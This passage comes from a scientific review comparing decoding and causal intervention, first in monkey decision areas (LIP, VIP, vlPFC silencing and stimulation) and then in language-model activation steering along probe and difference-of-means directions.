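The LIP injections did affect behavior in a separate task, in which the monkeys saw two targets flash, waited, and then looked at whichever they preferred. After the injection they chose targets on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9 percentage points less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. Katz and colleagues also looked for ways the monkeys might have compensated for the silencing in the motion task. The monkeys didn't come to rely more on early or late motion, and their performance didn't drift within or across sessions. In six more sessions, the researchers put both targets on the side represented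 by the silenced LIP, to make the other hemisphere less useful, and again found no clear change. They concluded that LIP's decision signals may reflect feedback from other areas or be a by-product of long training.

### Later experiments that found deficits

Katz and colleagues noted that they had not tried placing the motion, rather than a target, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons cover. Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, compared the two arrangements. Silencing parietal cortex affected decisions in both, but more when the stimulus lay in the affected field than when a response target did. This evidence suggests that LIP contributes more to judging what is on the screen than to selecting where to look. The null result of 2016 would then reflect where the stimulus and targets were placed,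 as well as the function of the area.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found a deficit even when the moving dots were on the unaffected side. They first mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found them spread over 6 to 10 mm from front to back. They silenced about 1.5 times the volume of cortex silenced in the two earlier studies. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two others judged which of two targets, one on each side, had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol, and the fourth received a gene for an inhibitory receptor that a separate drug switches on.

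In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. The bias then faded and was nearly gone by trial 500. It was also weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys given muscimol. In the fourth monkey, the bias depended on the drug dose, which may have hidden any change across sessions.

The recorded neurons stayed silent throughout, so the drug had not worn off. Two of the monkeys still preferred a treat on the unaffected side at the end of the session, so they had adjusted only for this task. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that other areas, the opposite LIP, or the still-active part of the same LIP took over, but their data don't show which.

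One of their analyses probably overstates the recovery. To show the bias fading, they pooled only sessions in which it was significant in the first 100 trials. Sessions chosen for a large initial bias will tend to show a smaller one later, even without any recovery. The weakening across sessions doesn't depend on that selection.

Compensation only partly explains the null result of Katz and colleagues. Their sessions had a median of 409 trials, so averaging over whole sessions would dilute a fading bias but not erase it. If the bias shrank evenly to zero over 500 trials, its average over the first 409 would still be about 60% of its initial size. Jeurissen and colleagues therefore add that the earlier injections probably missed many of the relevant neurons, which would make the deficit smaller and compensation faster. They also note that the highly visible moving elements in the 2016 task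 may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

The bias may fade because the animal corrects for it, although the experiment did not measure this. If the brain compares LIP activity between the two hemispheres, silencing one side adds a constant error to the comparison, which the animal can correct by shifting its criterion. Losing information about the stimulus is harder to repair, which would fit the lasting loss after silencing MT.

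### How silencing can miss a signal that the animal uses

An area can contribute to every decision and still be dispensable if other areas carry the same signal. Suppose two areas each hold an estimate of the motion, and the animal acts on their average. Both inherit the same noise from MT, with a variance of 1, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The average has a variance of 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. If one area is silenced, the animal relies on the other and the variance rises to 1.1. The animal's threshold is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it rises by only 2.4%. An experiment like the one in LIP could not detect this change, even though the silenced area had contributed half of the averaged estimate.

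Stimulating one area in the same animal would give a different result, because adding one unit to that area's estimate moves the average by half a unit, or about half a threshold, which is easy to detect. Silencing measures how much worse the animal does without an area, while stimulation measures how far the area's activity can move the choice. The two methods should agree only where no other area has a copy of the estimate.

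In mouse premotor cortex, the copy lay in the opposite hemisphere, and silencing both sides exposed it. In monkey parietal cortex, the copies may lie in several areas. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* is a study of how monkeys judge the number of items in a display. The word "unique" in its title is appropriate because LIP contains neurons tuned to number, and an inactivation result of this kind is evidence against a unique role but does not rule out a shared one.

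Jeurissen and colleagues state the general rule that an area can cause a behavior without being necessary for it. They also cite an experiment in which monkeys compensated within a single trial when light suppressed their MT neurons, so even brief silencing can fail to reveal an area's causal role.

### Strong heading signals in VIP

The ventral intraparietal area (VIP), next to LIP, poses a similar puzzle. Its neurons respond to optic flow and to signals from the vestibular organs of the inner ear, which sense the body's motion. They therefore carry information about heading, the animal's direction of movement. In these experiments, monkeys sit on a moving platform or watch an optic flow pattern, and report whether they are heading left or right of straight ahead.

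In *Evidence for a Causal Contribution of Macaque Vestibular, But Not Intraparietal, Cortex* (2016), Chen, Gu and colleagues found that silencing VIP did not significantly impair monkeys' heading judgments, whether the monkeys relied on visual or vestibular cues. Silencing the vestibular cortex did impair these judgments, as did silencing MSTd in a nearly identical experiment.

Yet VIP neurons predict the monkeys' choices better than MSTd neurons do. Individual neurons had about the same heading thresholds in both areas, so greater sensitivity doesn't explain the difference. The VIP recordings and injections came from different monkeys, so differences between animals might have caused the mismatch between the two sets of results. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, checked this by injecting the drug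 in another monkey, at VIP sites where earlier recordings had found strong links to choice, and the result was similar.

Electrical stimulation experiments in VIP disagree. In *Parietal Area VIP Causally Influences Heading Perception during Pursuit Eye Movements*, Zhang and Britten (2011) found that stimulation biased monkeys' heading judgments, with larger effects while their eyes were following a moving target. According to the review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, a later experiment by Yu and Gu found no significant effect of stimulation in VIP but did bias judgments by stimulating MSTd. Since pursuit adds motion to the retinal image that the brain has to discount, VIP may matter mainly when the eyes are moving. That would reconcile much of the evidence, but it needs to be tested by silencing and stimulating VIP in the same animals, with and without pursuit.

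### What choice correlation measures

Choice correlation makes the VIP puzzle less strange. It is the trial-by-trial relation between a neuron's activity and the animal's choice when the stimulus is held fixed. In the theory that Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues use, the animal forms an estimate of the stimulus by multiplying the population state by a readout r and adding up the products. The choice correlation of neuron k is then

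Cₖ = (Σr)ₖ / (σₖ √(rᵀΣr))

where Σ is the covariance of the neurons' trial-to-trial noise, σₖ is the standard deviation of neuron k, and (Σr)ₖ is the kth entry of Σ multiplied by r. That entry mixes the neuron's own weight with the weights of all the neurons that share its noise.

Choice correlations can be misleading about readout weights, as the two-neuron example from the theory section shows. In that example, the noise correlation is 0.8 and only neuron 1 carries signal. If the animal uses neuron 1 alone, neuron 2 has a weight of zero but a choice correlation of 0.8. If the animal uses the optimal readout, (1, −0.8), neuron 2 has a weight of −0.8 but a choice correlation of zero, and neuron 1 has a choice correlation of 0.6.

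When the readout is optimal, a neuron's choice correlation equals the animal's threshold divided by that neuron's own threshold. Experimenters can therefore test optimality without knowing the noise covariance Σ, which is very hard to measure. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues applied this test to 129 neurons in MSTd and 88 in VIP. On vestibular trials, choice correlations were 1.11 times the predicted values in MSTd, which is statistically indistinguishable from the optimum, and 2.37 times the predicted values in VIP.

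Chen, Deangelis and Angelaki (2013), in *Functional specializations of the ventral intraparietal area for multisensory heading discrimination*, offer a reason. The average noise correlation between pairs of neurons was 0.14 in VIP and 0.04 in MSTd. When neurons share more noise, each neuron's activity reflects more of the others' activity, so all of them can correlate more strongly with the choice without any of them having more influence on it.

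Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues asked which readouts could produce both the choice correlations and the silencing results. They found two opposite answers, depending on how noise limits the information in the two areas.

In their first model, noise in the two areas is independent and information grows with the number of neurons. The best fit gives VIP slightly more weight than MSTd (0.56 versus 0.44), whereas an ideal observer restricted to the same two dimensions would give MSTd 2.8 times the weight of VIP. The noise variance is 15 for the MSTd estimate and 45 for the VIP estimate, and the fitted weights give a combined variance of about 17. Silencing VIP would reduce the variance to 15, so the monkey would perform about as well as before despite losing more than half of its input. Silencing MSTd would raise the variance to 45, and performance would drop sharply.

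In the other model, the cortex inherits noise that is indistinguishable from a change in heading, so averaging over more neurons cannot remove it. VIP then has only about a fourteenth of MSTd's weight. It still predicts choices because it shares much of its noise with MSTd. With the fitted values, the two areas' estimates have a correlation of about 0.7.

The same null result is therefore consistent with VIP having more than half the weight or almost none. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish these cases. If VIP has the larger weight, silencing it should increase choice correlations in MSTd by a factor of 2.2. If VIP has little weight, they should hardly change (a factor of 0.9). The experiment would not require measuring noise correlations.

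Both models assume that choice correlations arise as signals flow forward from sensory neurons to the decision, but signals can also flow back. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* separated the influences of stimulus and choice on single neurons in MSTd and VIP. The tuning of MSTd neurons came mainly from the stimulus, while choice-related signals dominated in VIP and did not follow from the neurons' stimulus tuning. If VIP receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere, its choice correlations contain little information about its weight in the readout, and neither model applies without changes.

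Combining silencing with recording can also help identify where a choice signal comes from. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, a 2026 study of four monkeys, measured choice probability in local field potentials before and after silencing the local neurons' spikes in MT or in the visual area V4. Local field potentials are slow voltage changes that reflect input to a patch of cortex as well as its output. A choice signal that depends on local spiking should change when the spikes stop, but one that arrives from elsewhere need not. The study attributes different frequency bands of the field potential to different sources.

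### Sensory information that also informs the choice

Choice correlation is measured with the stimulus held fixed, so it doesn't show whether a neuron carries information about the stimulus. A neuron's activity might correlate with the choice only because it varies with the animal's alertness or its habit of looking left. Intersection information is meant to exclude such cases by counting only the part of a neuron's sensory information that also informs the choice.

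An early version of the idea was to check whether the animal performs better on trials where its neural activity indicates the right answer. Suppose a decoder reads the stimulus correctly from the recorded activity on 80% of trials, and the animal is right on 85% of those trials but only 60% of the rest. This correlation suggests that the animal uses the information. If the animal were right on 80% of trials in both groups, the information would seem to play no part in its behavior.

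This version depends on the experimenter's choice of decoder, which may not resemble what the brain does. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, replaced it with a definition based on the joint probabilities of the stimulus S, the neural response R and the choice C:

I(S; R; C) = min{SI(C : {S; R}), SI(S : {R; C})}

SI(C : {S; R}) is the information about the choice C that the stimulus S and the neural response R share, meaning what one could learn about C from either S or R alone. SI(S : {R; C}) is the information about S that R and C share. The measure takes the smaller of the two because two unrelated variables can still share information about a third. With SI(C : {S; R}) alone, a response that carries no stimulus information could receive a positive score.

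The result can't exceed the information between any two of the three variables (stimulus, neural response and choice). It is zero if the neurons drive behavior but carry no information about the stimulus, or if they encode the stimulus but are unrelated to the choice. It can also be zero when the response carries information about both the stimulus and the choice. For example, a group of neurons might encode the stimulus in spike timing and a general bias toward one answer in firing rate, while the animal uses only the rate. A decoder would find both signals, even though the animal uses none of the stimulus information.

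Pica and colleagues argue that a score of zero rules out a neural feature as a contributor to task performance. A positive score is much weaker evidence that the feature contributes, because a copy of a signal scores as high as the original even if the copy has no effect on behavior. LIP activity reflected both the evidence and the choice, so it would presumably score well even in the monkeys whose motion judgments remained intact when LIP was silenced.

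### Reading a decision as it forms

The measures so far compare trials after they have ended. Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, used natural variation as it happened. They recorded from the motor cortex of macaques judging moving dots and computed a decision variable from the population's activity at each moment. Its sign shows which choice the activity favors, and its size shows how strongly.

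The decision variable fluctuates a great deal within a trial. To test whether these fluctuations predict the monkey's choice, the researchers used the decoder to end the stimulus when the decision variable reached a chosen state, then looked at which answer the monkey gave. The variable's value at that moment predicted the choice substantially better than either the stimulus or the variable's average course for that stimulus. The variable sometimes changed sign during a trial, and these reversals had the statistical pattern expected of changes of mind.

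They also used the decoded state to trigger short, weak pulses of extra motion. The responses were evidence for an absorbing bound, a level of the decision variable at which the monkey commits and stops taking in evidence. A pulse that arrives after this point can't change the choice, even though the stimulus is still on the screen. The bound varied with time.

The pulse was a change on the screen that reached motor cortex through the monkey's visual system, so it tests the decision process and not the readout from motor cortex. The fluctuations could belong to a decision formed elsewhere that motor cortex follows closely. The bound still matters for experiments that stimulate neurons directly. Stimulation along a true readout direction would appear to have no effect if it came after the monkey had committed to a choice, so averaging over all trials would underestimate its effect.

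### A stimulation that affected the next choice

Tsunada, Cohen and Gold (2019), in *Post-decision processing in primate prefrontal cortex influences subsequent choices*, found a signal that seems to arrive too late to affect the current decision. Two monkeys heard a rapid series of tones, judged whether more of them were high or low, and moved a joystick as soon as they were ready. The researchers estimated when the monkeys committed to a choice by fitting the choices and response times with a model in which evidence accumulates to a bound. They recorded 103 neurons in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC), which receives input from the auditory cortex.

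A linear classifier could decode both the choice and the strength of the evidence from these neurons, but only after the estimated moment of commitment. Decoding accuracy peaked around the time of the reward. The signal is related to the task, but it appears too late to have helped form the choice.

The researchers designed the stimulation expecting vlPFC to help form the decision. On a random half of trials, they passed 25 to 75 µA through the electrode from the start of the sounds until the joystick moved. Across 32 sessions, stimulation did not systematically change choices on stimulated trials. The shift in the psychometric curve was unrelated to whether the neurons at the site preferred high or low choices (rank correlation ρ = 0.15, p = 0.43). The curve's slope did not change systematically either.

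Stimulation did shift the choice on the next trial. After stimulation at a site that preferred "high", the monkeys tended to choose "high", and the shift was larger at more selective sites (ρ = 0.60, p = 0.0003). The monkeys' usual habits do not explain this, because one tended to repeat a rewarded choice and the other to switch, yet in both the effect followed the site's tuning.

The effect on the next choice was less consistent than the overall correlation suggests. It held in both monkeys after a rewarded "high" choice, but only in one after a rewarded "low" choice (ρ = 0.91 versus 0.10). The current stopped when the joystick moved, before the recorded signals peaked, so it must have either left some trace that lasted into the next trial or changed how the monkey evaluated the choice it had just made. Tsunada and colleagues didn't record the population during stimulation, so they can't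 tell which.

As far as this experiment could detect, vlPFC activity meets the definition of behaviorally inert for the current choice. An experimenter who analyzed only the stimulated trials would have drawn only that conclusion.

### Where the methods agree about an area

The table compares the three kinds of evidence. The entries come from different monkeys and laboratories, and only Katz and colleagues recorded and silenced two areas in the same animals.

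| Area | Relation between activity and choice | Effect of silencing | Effect of stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | Weak | Large loss of sensitivity to motion | Choices shift toward the preferred direction |
| MSTd | Weaker than in VIP | Heading judgments get worse | Heading judgments shift |
| LIP | Strong | None detected in one study, a fading bias in another | Small bias toward the target the neurons represent |
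| VIP | Strong | None detected for heading | Bias in one study, none in another |
| vlPFC | Decodable after commitment | Not tested by Tsunada and colleagues | No systematic effect on the current choice, but a bias in the next |

Silencing and stimulation give consistent results in MT and MSTd. Activity in these areas correlates comparatively weakly with choice, as expected if the animal pools many neurons that each contribute a little. Choice correlations are higher in LIP than in MT and higher in VIP than in MSTd, the reverse of their order of causal influence. Activity in an area close to the final decision reflects noise from every earlier stage, so it predicts the choice well whether or not the choice depends on that area. Choosing stimulation targets by their correlation with choice would therefore favor such areas.

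The results of silencing and stimulation conflict most directly in LIP. Electrical stimulation there changes both choices and their timing. Katz and colleagues argue that the current also excites axons connecting LIP to other areas, so the effect may have come from those areas. The redundancy account explains the same results without that assumption, since stimulating an area can change choices even if silencing it has little effect because another area carries a copy of its signal. Using light to stimulate only cell bodies in LIP would test the objection about axons. Silencing LIP in both hemispheres, with the motion in the affected field and the first 100 trials analyzed separately, would show how much of the null result came from compensation.

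## Steering language models along probe directions

The disputes over LIP and VIP are hard to settle because nobody knows the readout and every tool affects neurons that the experimenter did not choose. A language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, allows a cleaner version of the same test. Researchers can read and overwrite every number inside it, and they can run the same prompt with and without the perturbation.

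Language models also show a gap between decoding and control. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) discuss the finding that the features which predict a model's behavior are not the ones that steer it, and credit Wattenberg and Viégas with naming it the "predict/control discrepancy". Bhalla and colleagues tested several ways of reading and changing activations in four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Success varied between features and models, and the changes often made the text less coherent. Asking for the desired behavior in the prompt worked better.

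### How a vector enters a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of several thousand numbers, which corresponds to the state of a neural population, and each layer adds its output to this list. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability of each possible next token.

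To steer the model, a researcher replaces the list h at one layer with h + αv, where v is the chosen vector and α sets the strength of the change. The later layers then run as usual on the altered numbers. The researcher can make this change at a single token or at every token the model writes.

Researchers usually take v to be either the coding direction (the difference of means between texts that have some property and texts that lack it) or the weights of a probe trained to detect the property. As in the brain, the two vectors differ because probe weights also cancel noise that the units share. Probe weights also depend on the training method, because a layer often has more units than a study has examples, and many weight vectors then separate the training texts perfectly.

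### Flipping an answer that precedes the reasoning

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer is sometimes fixed before it writes this reasoning. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible or whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

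The probe for each task is the mean activation for "yes" answers minus the mean for "no" answers, taken at the last token before the reasoning. It has no trained weights. It predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. (AUC is the chance that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing.) On the logic task, where written reasoning generally helped accuracy most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

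They then chose questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations toward the opposite answer at every token it wrote. As a control, they drew a new random vector for each question, perpendicular to the probe vector and equal in length. The probe vector flipped answers more effectively than the random ones in every model and task. But the random vectors also flipped many answers, and their flip rate generally leveled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Cox and colleagues attribute this to a general loss of reasoning ability under large pushes. Random pushes affected their two largest models less, so the probe vector's advantage was clearest in those models.

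The pushes that worked were large. As the formula is written, a strength of 1 adds the whole natural difference between the two answers, and one of Cox and colleagues' examples uses 8. There, the steered model claims that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and accepts a sentence about him that it had rejected. In other cases the written reasoning stayed true, but the conclusion no longer followed from it. At higher strengths the models increasingly wrote reasoning that was both false and illogical, and eventually gave answers that the software could not read.

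The cases where the model's reasoning was true but its conclusion was wrong suggest that steering changed the answer without acting through the written text. The explanation may be trivial, because steering was still on when the model wrote its final answer and could have favored one answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest turning steering off before the final phrase. It is similarly unclear how light in the mouse superior colliculus affected behavior. Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model, which is trained to deliberate before it answers. They could partly decode its answers, but steering rarely changed them.

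### Controls of equal length and controls of equal effect

A random vector of the same length is not a fair control for a steering vector, because it falls mostly along directions to which later layers barely respond. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the output of four models responds to small pushes in different directions. The output was sensitive mostly to a small set of directions, with a median effective number of 23 to 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the layer's dimensions. Difference-of-means vectors had 90% more influence on the output than random vectors of the same length, counting both intended and unintended changes.

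Some of the probe vector's advantage in the experiment on pre-committed answers may therefore come from general sensitivity. A stricter control would push along the same vector toward the answer the model already gives, which should leave the answer unchanged if the sign of the push matters.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move further from the originals.

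They also tested the range between the two usual vectors, using one formula:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

Here d is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. When λ is very small and Σ is invertible, the formula gives the direction of the optimal decoder's weights. When λ is very large, it gives the direction of the difference of means. In the two-neuron example, the optimal weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Setting λ to 1 changes the direction to (1, −0.4), and larger values bring it closer to (1, 0).

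Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B toward true answers and toward positive sentiment. In all six combinations of model and target, the best probe had a λ near the average variance per unit and an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The best steering vector had a λ of 10 to 316 times that variance, which puts it closer to the difference of means. The difference of means was a mediocre detector, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89.

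For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did at equal disturbance. If later layers read truthfulness as an optimal decoder would, the probe weights should have done better. (The worked example in the theory section compared pushes of equal length, so the prediction carries over only loosely.)

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate vector did 27 to 56% better. Most of that gain seems to come from a mismatch between the texts used to define the vectors and those used to test them. When Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The separation between the best probe and the best steering vector remained, and it held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They caution that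 vectors that disturb neutral sentences equally may not disturb the task equally.

### What determines whether a push reaches the output

In a network, researchers can calculate the readout that experimenters with animals have to infer. Shafran and Geva measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let c be a vector with 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, let q be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in every token's score for a small change in each activation. A small push p then changes the concept's probability by approximately

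r · p, with r = Jᵀ(diag(q) − qqᵀ)c

This is the same r · p as in the theory section, with a readout that depends on the current text through J and q. Shafran and Geva rewrite it as a product of three factors:

r · p = SD(Jp) × SD(c) × Corr(c, Jp)

The standard deviations and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the scores. The second, responsiveness, depends on how probable the concept already is. The third, alignment, measures whether the tokens whose scores rise are the ones that express the concept.

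Suppose steering raises the scores of all the concept's tokens by a small amount k and leaves the others unchanged. If the concept's tokens have total probability m, that probability rises by about k × m(1 − m). The increase is 0.25k when m is 50% but only 0.001k when m is 0.1%, which is 250 times smaller. Stimulating a monkey's cortex likewise changes ambiguous choices far more than easy ones.

Shafran and Geva steered toward 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text to measure how much each factor matters. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, compared with cases where all three factors were high. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering with a concept's vector made the concept less likely.

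The most effective direction for a concept also changed from passage to passage. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two passages were nearly perpendicular, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. When Shafran and Geva applied the best direction from one passage to another, its alignment was at most 40% of that of the second passage's own best direction. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise across contexts. The effect of stimulating the mouse striatum also depended on what the mouse was doing at the time.

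Shafran and Geva used the capacity measurements to build better steering vectors. For each concept, they found the 128 directions that later layers respond to most strongly and trained a probe that could use only those. They scored steering by combining how strongly the text expressed the concept with how fluent it remained. The median score rose by 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, 23% for Mistral 7B, 57% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 118% for Gemma 2 9B, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely on many directions that help detection but hardly affect the output. But the restricted probes often did no better than the difference of means, so the method mostly fixes a weakness of probe weights.

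Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a less compute-intensive way to predict whether steering will work. A model's output matrix normally acts after the last layer. Billa applied it to the activations at every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and counted how often the top-scoring token was already the right answer. The main test used 24 families of simple two-answer questions.

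Across these families, the score at the best layer predicted how far a difference-of-means vector could raise the probability of the target answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. These correlations are partly trivial, because families that scored near zero also did not respond to steering. Among families that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. In an earlier comparison of families with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was not significant (0.18).

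In Gemma 2 2B, the accuracy of a trained probe did not show where steering would fail. The probe was more than 93% accurate at all 26 layers, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa also steered this model from London toward Paris. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris, but steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, did nothing.

The score has exceptions. It was 0.50 for questions about gender, but steering raised the target word's probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. But under Shafran and Geva's formula, a concept with a probability of 0.4 is close to its most responsive. Since Billa found that the vector pointed at the right word, low capacity seems a likelier cause.

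Billa followed five question types layer by layer in Gemma 2 2B. For all five, the score was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply after layer 18. Steering that works only this late resembles applying an electrical current close to the muscles. It can produce the intended word without showing that the model uses the encoded property to work out an answer.

### Errors that probes detect and steering does not correct

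Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether a signal of failure can be used to correct the failure. Llama 3.1 8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu labels an error "overthinking" when the model answered the question correctly in at least 60% of its attempts but got it wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, which is a weak signal because always guessing the more common kind would give 66.7%. In the abstract, Liu describes the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of error equal weight, but the balanced accuracy reported in the analysis is 62.3%. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

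Liu then tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The set-ups included steering with differences of means or probe weights, at several layers at once, and along combinations of directions. Steering with vectors matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the component shared by the error vectors lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The probe's confidence on a question was unrelated to the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002, p = 0.97), so it could not be used to predict which questions steering would help.

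Liu estimates that a single test of this size had only about 20% power, but argues that so many results near zero would be almost impossible if the true effect were 2.5 points or more. That calculation treats the tests as independent, although they share questions and closely related vectors. Stronger support for the null result comes from a control, in which the same software did change how often the model refused requests when Liu pushed along a refusal direction (one-sided p = 0.008).

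Pushing along the direction also changed the model's answers, but did not make them more accurate. In the three set-ups that Liu examined in full, 38 to 56% of the answers changed, although a little randomness in how the model picks words may account for some of this.

Under the linear theory, a fixed vector changes the decision variable by the same amount on every question, which favors one response but does not help to tell right from wrong. Current in MT had the same kind of effect on monkeys' choices. Liu's steered models drifted toward a single answer option, which they chose in 33 to 52% of their responses. Because the correct option differs from question to question, a fixed vector could raise accuracy only by changing something general, such as how carefully the model reasons.

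Liu instead favors the explanation that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs. About 88% of the overthinking vector lay along a general direction separating wrong answers from right ones. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions did not. Liu concedes that the results fit equally well if correct reasoning depends on the direction itself. A small trained network that adjusted the activations differently in each state did raise accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong.

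A signal of error can still be used to decide when to withhold an answer. In Liu's test, dropping the 40% of answers that a probe rated least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points. Sadeghi and Becker got three models to abstain by steering them. They gave the models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They steered along the difference between the mean activations for questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts and for questions that it answered correctly at least once.

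The table shows the change in abstentions in percentage points. An uncertain error is a wrong answer that the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, and a confident error is one that it repeated in at least four. The random vector disturbed neutral text as much as the steering vector did.

| Model | Uncertain errors, steering vector | Confident errors, steering vector | Uncertain errors, random vector |
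|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 | +4 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

Steering rarely corrected a wrong answer, even on questions that the model had answered correctly in another attempt. The steering vector corrected 3% to 11% of these errors and a random vector corrected 6% to 9%, with only 33 to 71 such questions per model.

The labels in these experiments come from sampled answers, which can misclassify a question. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* by using an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target. The rules determine exactly whether the target is still reachable from any intermediate state. The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters on the puzzle. Probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUC that rose to about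 0.94 by the end of the reasoning.

Steering along probe weights or differences of means did not consistently improve that model's reasoning. Neither did steering along vectors that Nwadike and colleagues optimized directly to make correct answers more likely. The failure of the optimized vectors is the most informative, because choosing the wrong decoder cannot explain it. It fits the idea that a fixed vector cannot fix errors that need a different correction in each state.

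### Readout without control in a risk-taking task

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, began with the realization effect, the finding that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper, such as a share that has fallen in price, and less after a loss they have settled. They described situations of both kinds to language models and asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The models' answers varied with the wording but did not follow the human pattern.

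They then computed the difference between the mean activations for settled and open situations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, using 756 pairs of prompts. In 91% of new pairs, the settled prompt scored higher along this vector. Steering along it at strengths from −50 to +150 had little effect. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the strength was negative or positive, and the median change was zero for both wager and risk preference.

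Walsh and Barkett think it unlikely that the push was too weak, because reversing its sign did not reverse the effect. But a push that is too weak should have no effect in either direction. If they measured their projections along the same unit-length vector they added, their largest push was 150 units. The natural difference between settled and open situations was about 417 units in the training prompts and 137 in the prompts that asked for wagers. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the pushes that flipped answers could be several times the natural difference.

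The intervention also changed only the final token. A model can draw on every earlier token when it writes, and those tokens still carried the original status. The experiment therefore resembles silencing one hemisphere of a mouse's brain while the other keeps a copy of the signal.

In a rough check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each situation was settled or open, and it was right only 52% of the time. Steering raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20% at +100 and lowered it to 12% at −100, a small shift in the expected direction. The signal that the probe found evidently had little influence even on the model's direct answers about whether a situation was settled, so it is less surprising that steering did not change its wagers.

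### Steering compared with brain stimulation

At the chosen layer, steering adds exactly αv to the activations, with no spread to neighboring units and no inhibition from the circuit, and it can lower a unit's activity as easily as raise it. By contrast, electrical current applied to area MSTd sometimes shifted choices against the tuning of the stimulated site. If steering does not change behavior, the reason cannot be that the perturbation missed the intended direction, but the direction, layer, token or strength may still have been the wrong one to test.

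Exact delivery also lets researchers test the theory. Shafran and Geva used J and q to predict how far small pushes in 64 random directions would move the output, and the predictions closely matched the measured changes. Nobody can do this in cortex, where the equivalent of J is unknown.

Mouse premotor cortex can restore a disturbed plan with input from the other hemisphere, but nothing restores an altered layer within a single pass through a language model, because later layers do not send activity back to earlier ones. Models do have a slower feedback loop, since they reread their own text as they write. Liu, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) identified circuits that counteract steering, and Zur and colleagues (2025) found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its activations still encode uncertainty. The second result resembles the absorbing bound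 in monkeys' motion decisions.

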